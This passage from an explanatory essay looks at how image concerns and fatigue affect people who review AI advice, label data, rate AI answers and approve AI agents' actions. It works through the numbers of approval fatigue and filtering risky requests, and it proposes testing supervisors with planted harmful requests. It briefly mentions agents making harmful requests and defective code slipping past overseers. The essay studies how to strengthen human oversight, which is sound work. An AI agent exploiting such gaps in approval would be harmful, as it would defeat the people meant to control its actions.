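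Working conditions also matter. *Human review*, part of the ICO's audit material, advises organisations to give reviewers manageable caseloads, adequate training and independence. A reviewer with too many cases may accept all of the AI's advice or keep all her own answers, and changing who sees the records will not give her more time to think.

### People who label data and rate answers for AI training

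Almog's findings apply most directly to data labellers, because his Upwork participants believed they were doing an ordinary labelling job. The advice to hide reliance on AI has therefore been tested for this kind of work. If the 2.7-percentage-point loss in accuracy carried over to a set of 100,000 labels, about 2,700 more labels would be wrong, and a developer might then train a new model on them.

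A company that labels data can collect each worker's answer and the AI's separately and let software combine them, which a hospital may not be able to do. Nobody would then have to decide whether to back down. That would avoid the harm from visibility, which arose only after workers and the AI disagreed. Always taking the AI's answer would have beaten the workers' average accuracy, but it would have made the workers unnecessary. A better rule would use the worker's answer where she was very confident or where the AI often failed, and send the hardest disagreements to a second worker who had seen neither answer. This recommendation is an inference.

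Real labellers may have a stronger reason to resist the AI than Almog's labellers did, because he promised a fixed number of further jobs and few employers can do that. A labeller who thinks the company is deciding whether it still needs people has a financial motive to show that she often disagrees with the software, even if she doesn't care about her image.

Companies also pay people to compare AI answers, and then train models to produce the kind that raters prefer. If raters see an AI's suggested rating first, they must decide, as reviewers do, whether to accept or override it, but usually there is no correct answer to check their decision against. Like the people in the IQ experiments who never expected to learn their rank, raters may find it easy to discount bad news and believe that the AI is wrong when it disagrees with them. Concern for their social image may have the opposite effect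 if the company scores them on agreement with other raters, because they then do best by guessing the majority's view.

Monitoring could also lead people to hide their use of AI. Almog cites a study by Ling, Kale and Imas in which people under-reported their AI use even in a university survey with little at stake. A rater who expects the company to disapprove of AI use may consult a chatbot in another window and present its opinion as her own. The company would then train its model on preferences that came from a chatbot, believing they came from a person. No study found so far has tested how image concerns affect people who rate AI answers, so these predictions are inferred.

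### People who approve the actions of AI agents

Unlike a labeller, someone who supervises an AI agent usually has no answer of her own to compare with the agent's request to delete a file or send a message. Approving the request doesn't mean backing down, so she learns little about her judgement from doing it. The self-signalling model therefore predicts few protective overrides here. The 2026 evidence described at the start, on approval fatigue and on confident overseers who missed a coding agent's defects, also suggests that overseers accept too much.

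Fatigue probably explains more of this than image does. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, one request in 1,000 is harmful, and reading each one properly takes 30 seconds. A supervisor who reads them all will find, on average, one harmful request every five days, after more than eight hours of reading. If software passes on only the riskiest tenth of requests, and these include 80% of the harmful ones, she reads for ten minutes a day and finds a harmful request after about an hour of reading. But she never sees the other 20% of harmful requests, so the filter helps only if she would have missed more than that by skimming the full set.

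Image concerns could still make skimming worse. If she blocks a harmless request, the work is held up at once and her colleagues know who caused the delay, but the damage from a harmful request she approves may come weeks later and never be traced to her. A team that displays how quickly each person clears requests would add to the pressure to approve them. It would do better to measure how many planted harmful requests she stops and how many harmless ones she lets through, using requests that the software cannot carry out. These recommendations are also inferred.

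Protective overrides may return when an agent works in the supervisor's own speciality. A senior programmer who has to approve an agent's rewrite of her own code has an answer to defend, and may reject a sound change because accepting it would suggest that her version was poor. Researchers could test this by giving programmers equally good changes to their own code and to a stranger's, and keeping their choices private. If programmers rejected more of the changes to their own code despite stating equal confidence in both sets, self-image would be a plausible cause, although attachment to their own work could produce the same result.
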